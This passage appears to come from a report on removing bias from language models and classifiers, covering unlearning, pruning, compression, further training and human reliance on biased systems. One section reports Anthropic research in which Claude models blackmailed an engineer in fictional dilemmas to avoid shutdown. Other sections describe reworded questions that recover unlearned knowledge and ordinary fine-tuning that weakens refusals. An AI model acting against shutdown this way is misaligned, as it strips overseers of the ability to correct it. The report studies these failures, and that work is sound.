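Ma and colleagues infer that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context. They also conclude that, because a developer cannot anticipate every use of a general model, the firm that deploys it for a particular purpose should bear some of the liability for its bias. The poor transfer fits their account of how the model represents bias, but it comes from one model and could also be due to a weakness of the method. A neuron that responds to Black names in questions about loans may be involved in the topic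 as much as in the bias. Karvonen and Marks's direction for race did carry over to new material. Either way, a firm that prunes a model would need to test it in every setting where it plans to use it.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning starts from the data that caused a bias, rather than from the bias's location in the model as editing and pruning do. Researchers developed it for privacy, to handle cases where people ask a company to delete their records after a model has already trained on them.

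*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition: unlearning succeeds if the adjusted model behaves like a model trained without the data to be forgotten. Exact unlearning guarantees this by retraining without that data. SISA reduces the amount of retraining by dividing the data into subsets and saving checkpoints during training. To forget one record, the developer retrains from the last checkpoint that the record did not affect. Developers have to set this up before training, so SISA cannot help with an existing model that was trained without it.

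Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished weights to imitate the retrained model. The most basic version is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make the text in $D_u$ less probable, the reverse of ordinary training. Retraining a large language model for comparison is normally too expensive, so researchers settle for a model that no longer reproduces what was in $D_u$ and otherwise stays as it was.

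This definition suits a leaked phone number much better than a bias. A phone number may appear in a handful of documents, whereas the association between nurses and women comes from a huge number of sentences, most of them harmless on their own. Under SISA, almost every subset would contain some of these sentences, so the developer would have to retrain nearly everything. Deleting all text about female nurses would also leave the model without information about them, when the aim is for it to assign "he" and "she" equal probability where the context does not indicate which is correct.

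Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, measured how widely a bias can be spread across training data. They trained a simple linear model on Adult, a standard dataset in fairness research, and then removed each training example in turn to see how the gap in selection rates changed. Roughly half the examples made the gap wider, while a typical unlearning method removes only 20% of the data. Most of the examples it removes contribute little to the bias, but it treats them the same as the worst ones. That can damage the model or make it favour the other group. The examples' effects on fairness and accuracy were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.11, so removing examples that widen the gap does not generally improve predictions.

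They propose adjusting the influence of every example by a different amount. If $b_i(\epsilon_i)$ is the estimated effect on bias of changing example $i$'s weight by $\epsilon_i$, the method minimises

$$\sum_i b_i(\epsilon_i)+\lambda\sum_i\epsilon_i^2.$$

The squared term keeps each adjustment small. One constraint stops the total correction when the bias reaches zero, so that the bias does not reverse, and another rules out any estimated loss of accuracy. The estimates rely on a formula that is exact only in the limit of tiny changes to simple models. For large networks, Qiao and colleagues use rougher versions of it.

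### How BiasUnlearn works

BiasUnlearn, the method in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, adapts unlearning to make a model assign equal probabilities to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. It trains on both kinds of sentences from StereoSet and combines three losses.

The forgetting loss makes stereotyped sentences less probable. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives a sentence, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning began. The loss for that sentence is

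$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a setting. When $\beta=1$, $\sigma(-\log r)$ equals $1/(1+r)$, so the loss simplifies to $2\log(1+r)$. Its gradient is

$$\frac{2r}{1+r}\,\nabla\log\pi,$$

where $\pi$ is the sentence's current probability. Gradient ascent has the same gradient without the fraction in front. The fraction therefore measures how hard this loss pushes compared with gradient ascent.

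| Probability ratio $r$ | Gradient ascent | BiasUnlearn's forgetting loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |

Gradient ascent and BiasUnlearn's loss start by pushing a sentence's probability down with the same force, but once the sentence is a tenth as probable as before, BiasUnlearn's loss pushes less than a fifth as hard. Gradient ascent does not weaken and can keep lowering the probability until the model breaks down. Removing a bias rarely requires such large changes. If a stereotyped sentence is four times as probable as its counterpart, halving its probability and doubling the counterpart's makes them equal.

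The retention loss is the ordinary training loss on the anti-stereotyped sentences, so minimising it raises their probability. The last loss is a divergence penalty, which grows as the model differs more from its original version on unrelated text. BiasUnlearn minimises a weighted sum of all three. It uses LoRA, so only a small set of added weights changes.

Forgetting and retention both push the model towards anti-stereotyped sentences, so training can easily overshoot and leave it biased in that direction. To counter this, BiasUnlearn mixes a few anti-stereotyped sentences into the set to be forgotten. It also checks the stereotype score for each type of bias during training. If a score falls below 50, it swaps the forgetting and retention sets for that type, so that the model forgets anti-stereotypes until the score recovers.

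To see what each part contributes, the researchers removed them one at a time and trained GPT2-large for 1,000 steps.

| Version | Stereotype score | Language-modelling score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 53.7 | 93.0 |
| Without the retention loss | 47.6 | 57.7 |
| Without the divergence penalty | 43.1 | 88.2 |
| Without the mixed-in anti-stereotypes | 44.7 | 86.8 |

Of the three parts, the retention loss matters most for keeping the model fluent. Leaving out either of the other two made the bias reverse further. Direct preference optimisation on the same sentences also pushed the bias score below 50, and the score kept falling, so an operator using this method would have to stop training at exactly the right point.

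### How well BiasUnlearn works

On Llama 3 8B, BiasUnlearn lowered the overall StereoSet score from 67.69 to 51.71. The language-modelling score dropped by only 0.4 points, compared with 26 points after BiasEdit. BiasUnlearn had trained on StereoSet's test split, so CrowS-Pairs is better evidence. The CrowS-Pairs scores fell from 60.3 to 49.6 for gender, from 59.1 to 50.3 for race and from 74.3 to 52.4 for religion.

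Loading the added weights trained on the basic Llama 3 into the version that Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions also reduced bias. The arithmetic is the same as with task vectors. The stereotype score fell from 66.0 to 50.8, about as close to 50 as training that version directly had brought it, and the language-modelling score fell by 1.2 points. For Mistral 7B, the transferred weights lowered the stereotype score from 65.2 to 53.6. Performance on other language tasks hardly changed in either model.

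The transfer supports the view that both versions of a model share the associations formed in pretraining, which Yahia and colleagues also found when they transplanted activations. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* predicts that models fine-tuned from a debiased base will be essentially unbiased. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers added the correction after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a corrected model could weaken the correction or introduce a new bias.

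BiasUnlearn performed much less well in an independent rerun. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MASCRDM*, used it as a baseline for their own system, which monitors a model for bias during training. BiasUnlearn lowered the CrowS-Pairs score only from 65.4 to 63.6 on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 64.5 to 61.7 on Qwen3-8B.

They also tested the models on BBQ. Besides its ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is right, it has questions that the context does answer.

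| Llama 3.1 8B on BBQ | Before | After BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ambiguous questions | 41.5% | 56.6% |
| Accuracy, questions with an answer | 52.6% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy, all questions | 47.1% | 48.9% |
| Bias score, ambiguous questions (0 is best) | 3.97 | 1.70 |

Overall accuracy rose slightly, but the model got worse at questions it should have been able to answer. The most likely explanation is that it had learned to answer "unknown" more often, whatever the context. An employer would not want a screening model that became fairer by ignoring the qualifications in a CV. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 2.8 points.

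The two studies differ in ways that could explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues used newer models, and their fine-tuning data mixed general instructions with StereoSet's stereotyped sentences to imitate a biased dataset. They were also promoting a competing method, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than a baseline. Still, the rerun suggests that BiasUnlearn's results may depend heavily on the model and settings.

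### Forgetting the wrong thing

Unlearning can also erase something other than its target. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make image classifiers forget a whole class, such as waterbirds. In training, 99.5% of the photographs in that class had the usual background, which for waterbirds is water. After standard gradient ascent, the classifier still recognised 35% of the waterbirds, whereas a model retrained without them would recognise none. Its accuracy on waterbirds pictured against land had improved.

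The researchers suspected that unlearning had removed information about the background instead of the bird, which they call shortcut unlearning. To check, they trained a probe to predict the background from the classifier's activations, and it was much less accurate after unlearning than before. This happened because the classifier had relied mainly on water to recognise waterbirds, so weakening that link was the easiest way to lower the probability it assigned to that class for the photographs.

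The remedy, CUPID, first separates the photographs the classifier recognised by a shortcut from the others. To do this, it changes the weights slightly and measures how much the loss rises, which tends to be very little for the shortcut photographs and much more for the others. It then identifies the weights that matter most for the other photographs and updates them separately. With CUPID, the classifier recognised only 6.9% of the waterbirds.

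Losing the shortcut might help someone trying to reduce bias, but it shows that the data chosen for forgetting do not determine what the model forgets. An operator trying to unlearn a stereotype could similarly erase something that merely tends to occur with it. Kwon and colleagues did not test this on language models or social stereotypes, but their probe would be a sensible check there too.

The fairness figures can also improve because the model has stopped working. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal, 2025) tested several methods on a classifier that detects smiles in CelebA photographs. The classifier had been trained on about 60,000 photographs of smiling women and only 10,000 of smiling men. The table shows the percentage by which each method narrowed the gap between men and women in selection rates and in equalized odds. A minus sign means the gap widened.

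| Method | Test accuracy | Selection-rate gap narrowed by | Equalized-odds gap narrowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | – | – |
| Retraining without the biased subset | 92.3% | −29.6% | 1.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 50.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| LoRA | 88.3% | −11.8% | 18.8% |
| Distillation from the retrained model | 91.0% | 57.6% | −71.1% |

Gradient ascent almost closed both gaps, but accuracy fell to 50.9% on a yes-or-no question, about the same as random guessing, which would also treat men and women equally. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the 97% improvement as coming with minimal loss of accuracy. Gradient ascent also ranked first on this task in the study's combined score for fairness, accuracy, privacy, forgetting and speed.

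Retraining without the biased subset widened the gap in selection rates. Unlearning methods try to imitate that retrained model, so an approximate method that copied it perfectly could still leave the classifier less fair than before.

The methods also ranked differently on another task, in which Aylapuram and colleagues added a red patch to half the training pictures of birds. LoRA worked best there, narrowing both gaps by 30%, though accuracy fell from 85.5% to 79.0%. Fine-tuning the classifier on pictures with the patch covered widened both gaps by 35%, apparently because the classifier began to use the patch's absence as a clue.

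## Whether a removed bias stays removed

A repair that passes its first test can still fail once the model is in use. The removed bias may return when users word their requests differently, or after an engineer compresses the model or trains it further. The repair may also have worsened another bias that nobody measured. Researchers have tested all of these possibilities, though often on unlearned facts or safety training instead of social bias.

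### Spillover into other biases

Spillover is a change in one bias caused by an intervention aimed at another. To measure it, Chand and colleagues applied four methods to ten open models with one to seven billion weights, targeting stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession one at a time. After each of the 160 interventions, they measured all four kinds of stereotype with StereoSet, which gave 160 evaluations of the targeted bias and 480 of the others.

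The main measure was ICAT, StereoSet's combined score for stereotyping and language ability. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 33 of 160 cases (20.6%). Scores for the other biases got significantly worse in about 151 of 480 evaluations (31.5%). Interventions aimed at race, for example, worsened the race score by an average of 1.70 points and the profession score by 3.20.

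ICAT combines a stereotype score with a language-modelling score, so it can fall without any increase in bias. A model with a stereotype score of 60 and a language-modelling score of 95 has an ICAT of 76. If an edit lowers the language-modelling score to 85 and leaves the stereotype score at 60, ICAT drops to 68. Language-modelling scores fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more, so some of the 31.5% is probably general damage rather than added bias.

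Chand and colleagues also counted how often each method lowered the stereotype score for the bias it targeted.

| Method | What it changes | Runs that lowered the targeted score |
|---|---|---|
| BiasEdit | Weights in the second-to-last layer | 72.5% |
| Prompt debiasing | The instructions | 45.0% |
| Activation patching | Activations in the last five layers, by projection | 42.5% |
| Logit steering | Activations in the second-to-last layer, by projection | 35.0% |

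Each percentage comes from 40 runs. An edit that moved the scores at random would lower them about half the time, so only BiasEdit clearly did better than chance. An overshoot, such as a fall from 52 to 30, also counts as a success. BiasEdit's effects varied far more than those of the other methods. It produced the three most beneficial spillovers, but one of them came with a drop of more than 20% in the language-modelling score.

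The result for prompts is unsurprising because seven of the ten models were base models. These had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so asking them to avoid stereotypes was unlikely to work.

Chand and colleagues attribute the spillover to overlap between concepts inside the models. Western training text often discusses religion together with ethnicity, gender roles and particular jobs, so editing one can disturb the others. Projection may also contribute, because it can strengthen whatever it leaves behind. Religion showed the largest beneficial and harmful spillovers, but the test had only 78 items about religion, so one changed answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points.

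The study used one benchmark, whose items are noisy and reflect American stereotypes, and its models were small by current standards. Its results are a good reason to measure other biases after a repair, but weak evidence of how often repairing a large hiring model would cause spillover.

Measuring gender and race bias separately can still miss a harm, as Chand and colleagues point out. Suppose a screener selects 70% of Black men and white women but only 30% of Black women and white men, and the four groups are the same size. The selection rate is then 50% for men, for women, for Black applicants and for white applicants. The gender gap and the race gap are both zero, yet a Black woman is less than half as likely to be selected as a white woman.

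Bias tests do not detect all the damage that unlearning can do. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) found that unlearning can also remove harmless knowledge that standard benchmarks do not test.

### Unlearned facts and new questions

Unlearning is a clean way to test whether new wording undoes a repair, because researchers can choose exactly what the model should forget. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on all 4,000 questions and answers in TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. They then used six methods to make the model forget some of those authors. Two methods work through the prompt, and four change the weights.

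The standard measure, forget quality, compares the model's behaviour on questions about the forgotten authors with that of a model that never trained on those authors. A higher score means the two behave more alike. The two prompt-based methods scored 0.266 and 0.405 when the task was to forget two authors. With 20 authors, both scored below 0.01, so the researchers left them out of the next stage.

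In that stage, a second model rewrote each of the 40 questions about the two authors in eight styles, such as role play or a claim of authority, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each reply revealed.

| Method | Forget quality | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
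| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

NPO, SimNPO and AltPO train the model away from its old answers, while RMU redirects the activations that the forgotten subject produces. SimNPO scored almost perfectly on forget quality, but the rewritten questions recovered three-quarters of the answers. Even the "direct" style, which asks almost the original question, recovered answers 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Forget quality compares patterns of behaviour instead of counting correct answers, which probably explains part of the contradiction.

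The recovery rates may be too high, though. The judging model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a recovery. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and found that the judge was wrong about three. In one of these, the unlearned model had invented jobs for an author's parents, and the judge scored the reply 0.739. Some correct answers are also easy to guess. In one counted recovery, the model said that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City.

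The main results compare the unlearned models with the model before unlearning. A model that had never learned about these authors would be a more informative comparison, because its score would show how much guessing contributes to the other scores. If it scored 60%, for example, NPO would have removed about half of what the original model had learned about them.

Plain questions in seven other languages recovered only 2.95% of the answers. That test scored each reply by the words it shared with the reference answer, so Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing its result directly with the others.

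In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) found that even ordinary follow-ups, such as asking a model to reconsider, brought back many answers it had seemed to forget. Stronger unlearning reduced this recovery, but partly by making the models rigid. Before unlearning, Llama 3 8B almost always changed a wrong answer when told it was wrong. After unlearning with RMU, it did so only 18% of the time.

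Test results also depend on how the answers are collected. In a November 2026 Anthropic study, 14 of 23 unlearned models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

### From facts to biases

These results carry over to bias only in part. One reply can reveal that a model still knows a fact, but a bias is a difference between many judgements about two groups. A recruiter who pastes in CVs is also not trying to bring the bias out. The 72.8% recovery rate is therefore not an estimate of how often a removed bias would return. But the model learned about the invented authors in one short round of fine-tuning, whereas it learned gender stereotypes from a huge amount of pretraining text, so they may be harder to remove.

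The need to test with new wording does carry over, as Karvonen and Marks's hiring prompts showed. Random sampling is another useful check. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, while many tests take only the most probable one. According to *Leak@k*, information that seems to be gone in such tests reliably resurfaces under random sampling. Taking only the most probable answer can also hide a bias. Suppose a screening model gives "yes" a probability of 90% for men and 60% for equally qualified women. The most probable answer is yes for everyone, so the test finds no gap, whereas random sampling would reveal a gap of 30 percentage points.

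A bias repair should leave a model with the judgement it would have reached without the biased data, so forgetting that data is also not enough. *RESTOR* (Rezaei et al., 2025) tested unlearning methods against this stricter goal and found that some made a model forget the bad data without restoring what it would otherwise have known.

### Compression

Operators often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Quantization does this by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values, so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 values, and four bits allow 16.

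Compressing a model by rounding its weights can erase a repair. If a repair moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and the permitted values are 0.1 apart, both numbers round to 0.4, so the compressed model has the same weight as it would without the repair. Operators normally prefer small weight changes because they do less damage, but these are also the easiest to round away.

The LessWrong post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* describes how Zhang et al. (2024) applied 4-bit quantization to versions of Llama-2-7B that had undergone unlearning, which restored a substantial fraction of what the models had supposedly forgotten. The post also replicates the finding on the TOFU benchmark. A developer who tests the full model and then releases a compressed version could therefore release a model that behaves quite differently from the one it tested.

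DeepSeek-R1-70B is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning. It refuses to discuss many subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. The search company Perplexity fine-tuned it again to remove this political bias and called the result R1-1776. Perplexity then tested R1-1776 on a fixed set of questions and found no political censorship.

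Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched more widely. Their program gets a model to list sensitive topics, checks which ones it refuses to help with, and uses the refused topics to start further searches. They first tried it on a model whose safety training data is public. It found 83% of the 36 topics that the developers had trained the model to refuse.

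In a test of two copies of R1-1776, the one with 8-bit weights refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the one with the original 16-bit weights refused none. For example, the 8-bit copy declined to explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, while the other described the protests. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's live service was running the 8-bit version, although the company had evaluated the 16-bit version during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

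The original Llama model answers questions on these topics, so the restrictions must have come from DeepSeek's fine-tuning. Evidently, a bias introduced after pretraining can also survive an attempt to remove it. A plausible cause is that rounding erased a small correction, but a single case cannot confirm this.

### Harmless further training

Further training can weaken a repair even if the new data have nothing to do with it. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, took two models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 3,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded and the safety margin, which is how well the refusals survive random changes to the weights.

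They compared three ways of choosing the 3,000 examples: by high gradient, by moderate gradient and at random. An example's gradient shows how strongly training on it changes the weights.

| Model | Training examples | Safety margin kept | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 100% | 2.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 72.6% | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | High gradient | 62.2% | 18.4% |
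| Qwen-2.5-7B | Moderate gradient | 83.4% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 100% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 78.0% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | High gradient | 72.2% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradient | 87.6% | 4.9% |

The high-gradient examples tended to be tasks with very short answers, unlike the longer replies these models normally give. In a separate comparison, examples with the lowest gradients preserved the refusals better than those with moderate gradients, but performance on the new tasks was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower.

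Bach and colleagues link the damage to elasticity, the tendency of an aligned model to return towards its pretrained behaviour. After training on the high-gradient examples, Qwen's predictions diverged less from the pretrained model's (0.14) than from the aligned model's (0.25). Llama's predictions stayed much closer to the aligned model's (0.14) than to the pretrained model's (0.51), so Llama returned only partially, if at all.

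Bach and colleagues studied refusal of harmful requests, which differs from equal treatment of groups, but a firm that removes a bias from a model and then fine-tunes it on ordinary company documents does much the same thing they did. Training on data that contain the bias is riskier still, as *BiasFlow* showed with its hair-colour classifier.

Unlearned facts can return in the same way. Pan and Wang cite work by Hu and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data brought them back. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a test in which several models were briefly retrained on the subject they had unlearned. Models that had used older methods quickly regained the knowledge, while those that had used a new method called LOCUS regained it significantly more slowly. Slower recovery may be enough for an operator that expects to do only light fine-tuning, although it doesn't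 mean the knowledge has been removed.

This kind of test can also understate how well a repair worked. Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests introduce so much new information that they teach the model the material again. A bias that appears after further training may therefore be the old one returning or a new one learned from the latest data. The paper also reports that results varied significantly from task to task.

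### Corrective training that generalises

Corrective training can fix the cases it covers without fixing the rest of the problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over three such tests. Training it first on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. Using examples that more often discussed the ethical reasons for the behaviour lowered it to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this data lowered it to about 1%.

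They then tried examples in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. The model trained on the advice also generalised better, doing best on a broader automated test of misbehaviour, whereas training on near-copies of the original dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

An employer could make the same mistake with bias. It might train a model on thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in name until the gap between them disappeared, and still have a model that wrote biased performance reviews. It would also have lost its best test, because a gap of zero on CV pairs would no longer be good evidence of how the model behaves on other tasks. Explaining the reasons for fair treatment in the training data might help, but Kutasov and colleagues studied misbehaviour in their own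 company's models, so this is only a promising idea for bias.

Their work also provides some evidence that a repair can last. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems that act well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such improvements did not fade during later reinforcement learning. However, that later training also reduced misbehaviour in a model that had not seen the documents, so it was reinforcing the repair, which a customer's fine-tuning might not do.

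### A test for lasting repairs

An operator can check for most of these failures before release. For example, a firm that wants to remove the gender gap from its open-weight CV-screening model could proceed as follows.

1. Before the repair, choose the measures and the largest acceptable gap, and set aside test material that the repair will not use.
2. After the repair, measure the gender gap, the gaps for other groups and combinations of groups, and the model's accuracy at screening. Report each figure separately.
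3. Repeat the tests with realistic details about the employer, follow-up questions and related tasks such as performance reviews. Draw several answers to each prompt, with the same settings as the live service.
4. Compress the model exactly as the live service will, and fine-tune a copy on a sample of the firm's ordinary documents. Test again after each change.
5. Put the original, unrepaired model through the same changes and the same tests.

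The comparison with the original model helps to separate a bias that has returned from one that the new data have added. Let $G_o$ and $G_r$ be the gaps in the original and repaired models, and $G_o'$ and $G_r'$ the gaps after a later change to both. The share of the repair that survives is

$$\frac{G_o'-G_r'}{G_o-G_r}.$$

Suppose the repair cut the gap from 10 points to 2, and fine-tuning on company documents then raised it to 6. If the same fine-tuning left the original model with a gap of 9, the difference between the two models has shrunk from 8 points to 3. The surviving share is $3/8$, or about 38%, so fine-tuning has undone most of the repair. If the original model's gap instead grew to 14, the difference is still 8 points and the share is $8/8$. The repair has held, and fine-tuning has added 4 points of bias to both models.

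Detecting a small gap in selection rates requires a large test. When selection rates are near 30%, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1 percentage point even with 4,000 separate CVs per group, so the firm could not reliably detect a 1-point change. Pairs of CVs that differ only in the name usually give a more precise estimate from the same number of CVs.

A firm that uses a model through a provider's interface can carry out only the first three steps. It should repeat them regularly, in case the provider switches to a compressed version without telling its customers.

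## People, software and records that depend on the biased system

A repaired model can pass every test while harm continues, because people, software and records still reflect the old model. A program that added points to offset the bias may keep adding them after the model stops deducting them. A recruiter may have picked up the model's bias, and repairing the model doesn't give the job to an applicant it wrongly rejected last year.

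### Software that offsets the old bias

Engineers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that a quick solution creates later. Sculley, Holt and colleagues argue in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), from experience at Google, that machine learning systems build up this debt quickly. One reason is that a model mixes many signals, so altering one input, one setting or some of the training data can change how it uses all the rest. They call this "changing anything changes everything". The spillover between biases that Chand and colleagues measured is an example within a single model.

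Changes can also affect other programs. A screener might write its scores to a shared database, where another department's program starts using them to suggest starting salaries. Sculley and colleagues call such a program an undeclared consumer. The team that repairs the screener cannot warn people it doesn't know about, which is a good reason to restrict who can read the scores.

A correction cascade arises when a team builds a second program to correct a model's output instead of changing the model. Suppose a screener scores equally qualified groups of men and women, but gives women 5 points too few. Both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the average is 60 for men and 55 for women. A shortlisting program selects everyone above 65. Its developers notice the gap and add 5 points to every woman's score. Later, another team repairs the screener without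 telling the developers.

| Screener | Shortlisting program | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points too low for women | No adjustment | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 points too low for women | Adds 5 points | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 2 points too low for women | Adds 5 points | 30.9% | 42.1% |
| No bias | Adds 5 points | 30.9% | 50.0% |

The repair turns equal selection rates into a 19.1-point gap in women's favour, larger than the original gap of 15.0 points. A partial repair does less damage than a complete one. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock, because each improvement to the model makes the whole system worse. Removing the adjustment first would bring back the original gap until the screener was ready, so the two teams have to make their changes together.

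In this example, someone could find the adjustment and delete it. If the shortlisting program were a model trained to predict which candidates pass their interviews, it could learn the same adjustment from hobbies or wording in the CVs. Nobody would have written that adjustment down, so removing it would require more training. Sculley and colleagues suggest teaching the original model to handle such cases, or building a separate model. Their paper describes engineering experience and doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

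### Users who know where the model fails

People also adjust to a model's mistakes. A recruiter who has noticed that a screener undervalues women may take a second look at every woman it rejects. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested what happens to this kind of knowledge when the model changes.

In one experiment, online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. The player could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the answer computed and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting would earn nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

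Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which fixed some errors but introduced new ones. Players with the compatible update did better than they would have with the old Marvin, while those with the incompatible one did worse, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

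The payments show why. A player who accepts everything except blue squares earns an average of 3.2 cents a round from the old Marvin. Suppose that after the update Marvin is right about all the blue squares, and its errors, now 15% of all objects, fall elsewhere. With the same strategy, the player is right in 65% of rounds and wrong in 15%, and earns

$$0.65\times4-0.15\times16=0.2\text{ cents}.$$

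The game exaggerates the problem in one respect. Bansal and colleagues assigned the correct labels at random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves. A recruiter who reads the CVs has a better chance of noticing that the screener has changed.

The researchers measure compatibility as the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also gets right. Ordinary retraining can score badly on this measure. In one test, they trained one simple classifier on 200 examples to predict hospital deaths, and another on 5,000. The second was better overall, but it was right in only 40% of the cases that the first had got right.

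Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss $L$:

$$L_c=L+\lambda\,\mathbb 1[\text{old model was right}]\,L.$$

The second term increases the penalty for an error if the old model had avoided it, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the increase. On data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, the penalty could make updates more compatible with little loss of performance, although high compatibility reduced performance more. The formula suits a bias repair because it protects only the old model's correct answers. Bansal and colleagues also tried a version that rewards imitating the old model in every case, which would preserve its bias. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, but the benefit varied widely, and some versions made the trade-off worse for some users.

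The recruiter still won't learn from a compatible update that the bias has gone. If the recruiter keeps giving a second chance only to rejected women, the result resembles that of the shortlisting program.

### People who repeat the model's errors

Users who have not noticed a bias may adopt it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of cells in two colours. The correct answer depended on which colour was more common. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which was always wrong about images with a 40/60 mix of dark and light cells and right about the others.

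In the second experiment, 199 participants were in two groups. One group classified 60 images with the AI's help and then 25 without it, while the other worked unaided throughout. In the third experiment, 197 participants classified 40 images with the AI's help and 40 without it, some starting with the help and others without. The table gives the error rates on the 40/60 images.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
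|---|---|---|
| Second: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its errors after it was gone. They also tended to classify new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of the AI's bias. Practising first without the AI did not protect people once its recommendations appeared. In the third experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, but this was not enough to protect them.

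The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the AI's advice very probably caused the extra errors. The errors may have persisted because participants had learned a new rule from the AI, or because they needed time to start examining the images carefully again. The experiments tested students and online volunteers in a single session, so they cannot show whether a recruiter would keep a screener's bias for months, or whether a doctor with years of training would pick one up as easily.

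*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a similar effect in several kinds of task, including one that used a popular image generator. If recruiters' decisions later become training data, a bias they inherited from the model could return to it, much as beliefs circulate between people and AI in the lock-in hypothesis.

### Skills after working with AI

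An operator that discovers a serious bias may want to switch the system off while engineers repair it, which is safe only if people can still do the work without it. The best-known evidence that they may do it less well comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths. After that, the clinics used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after,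 a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

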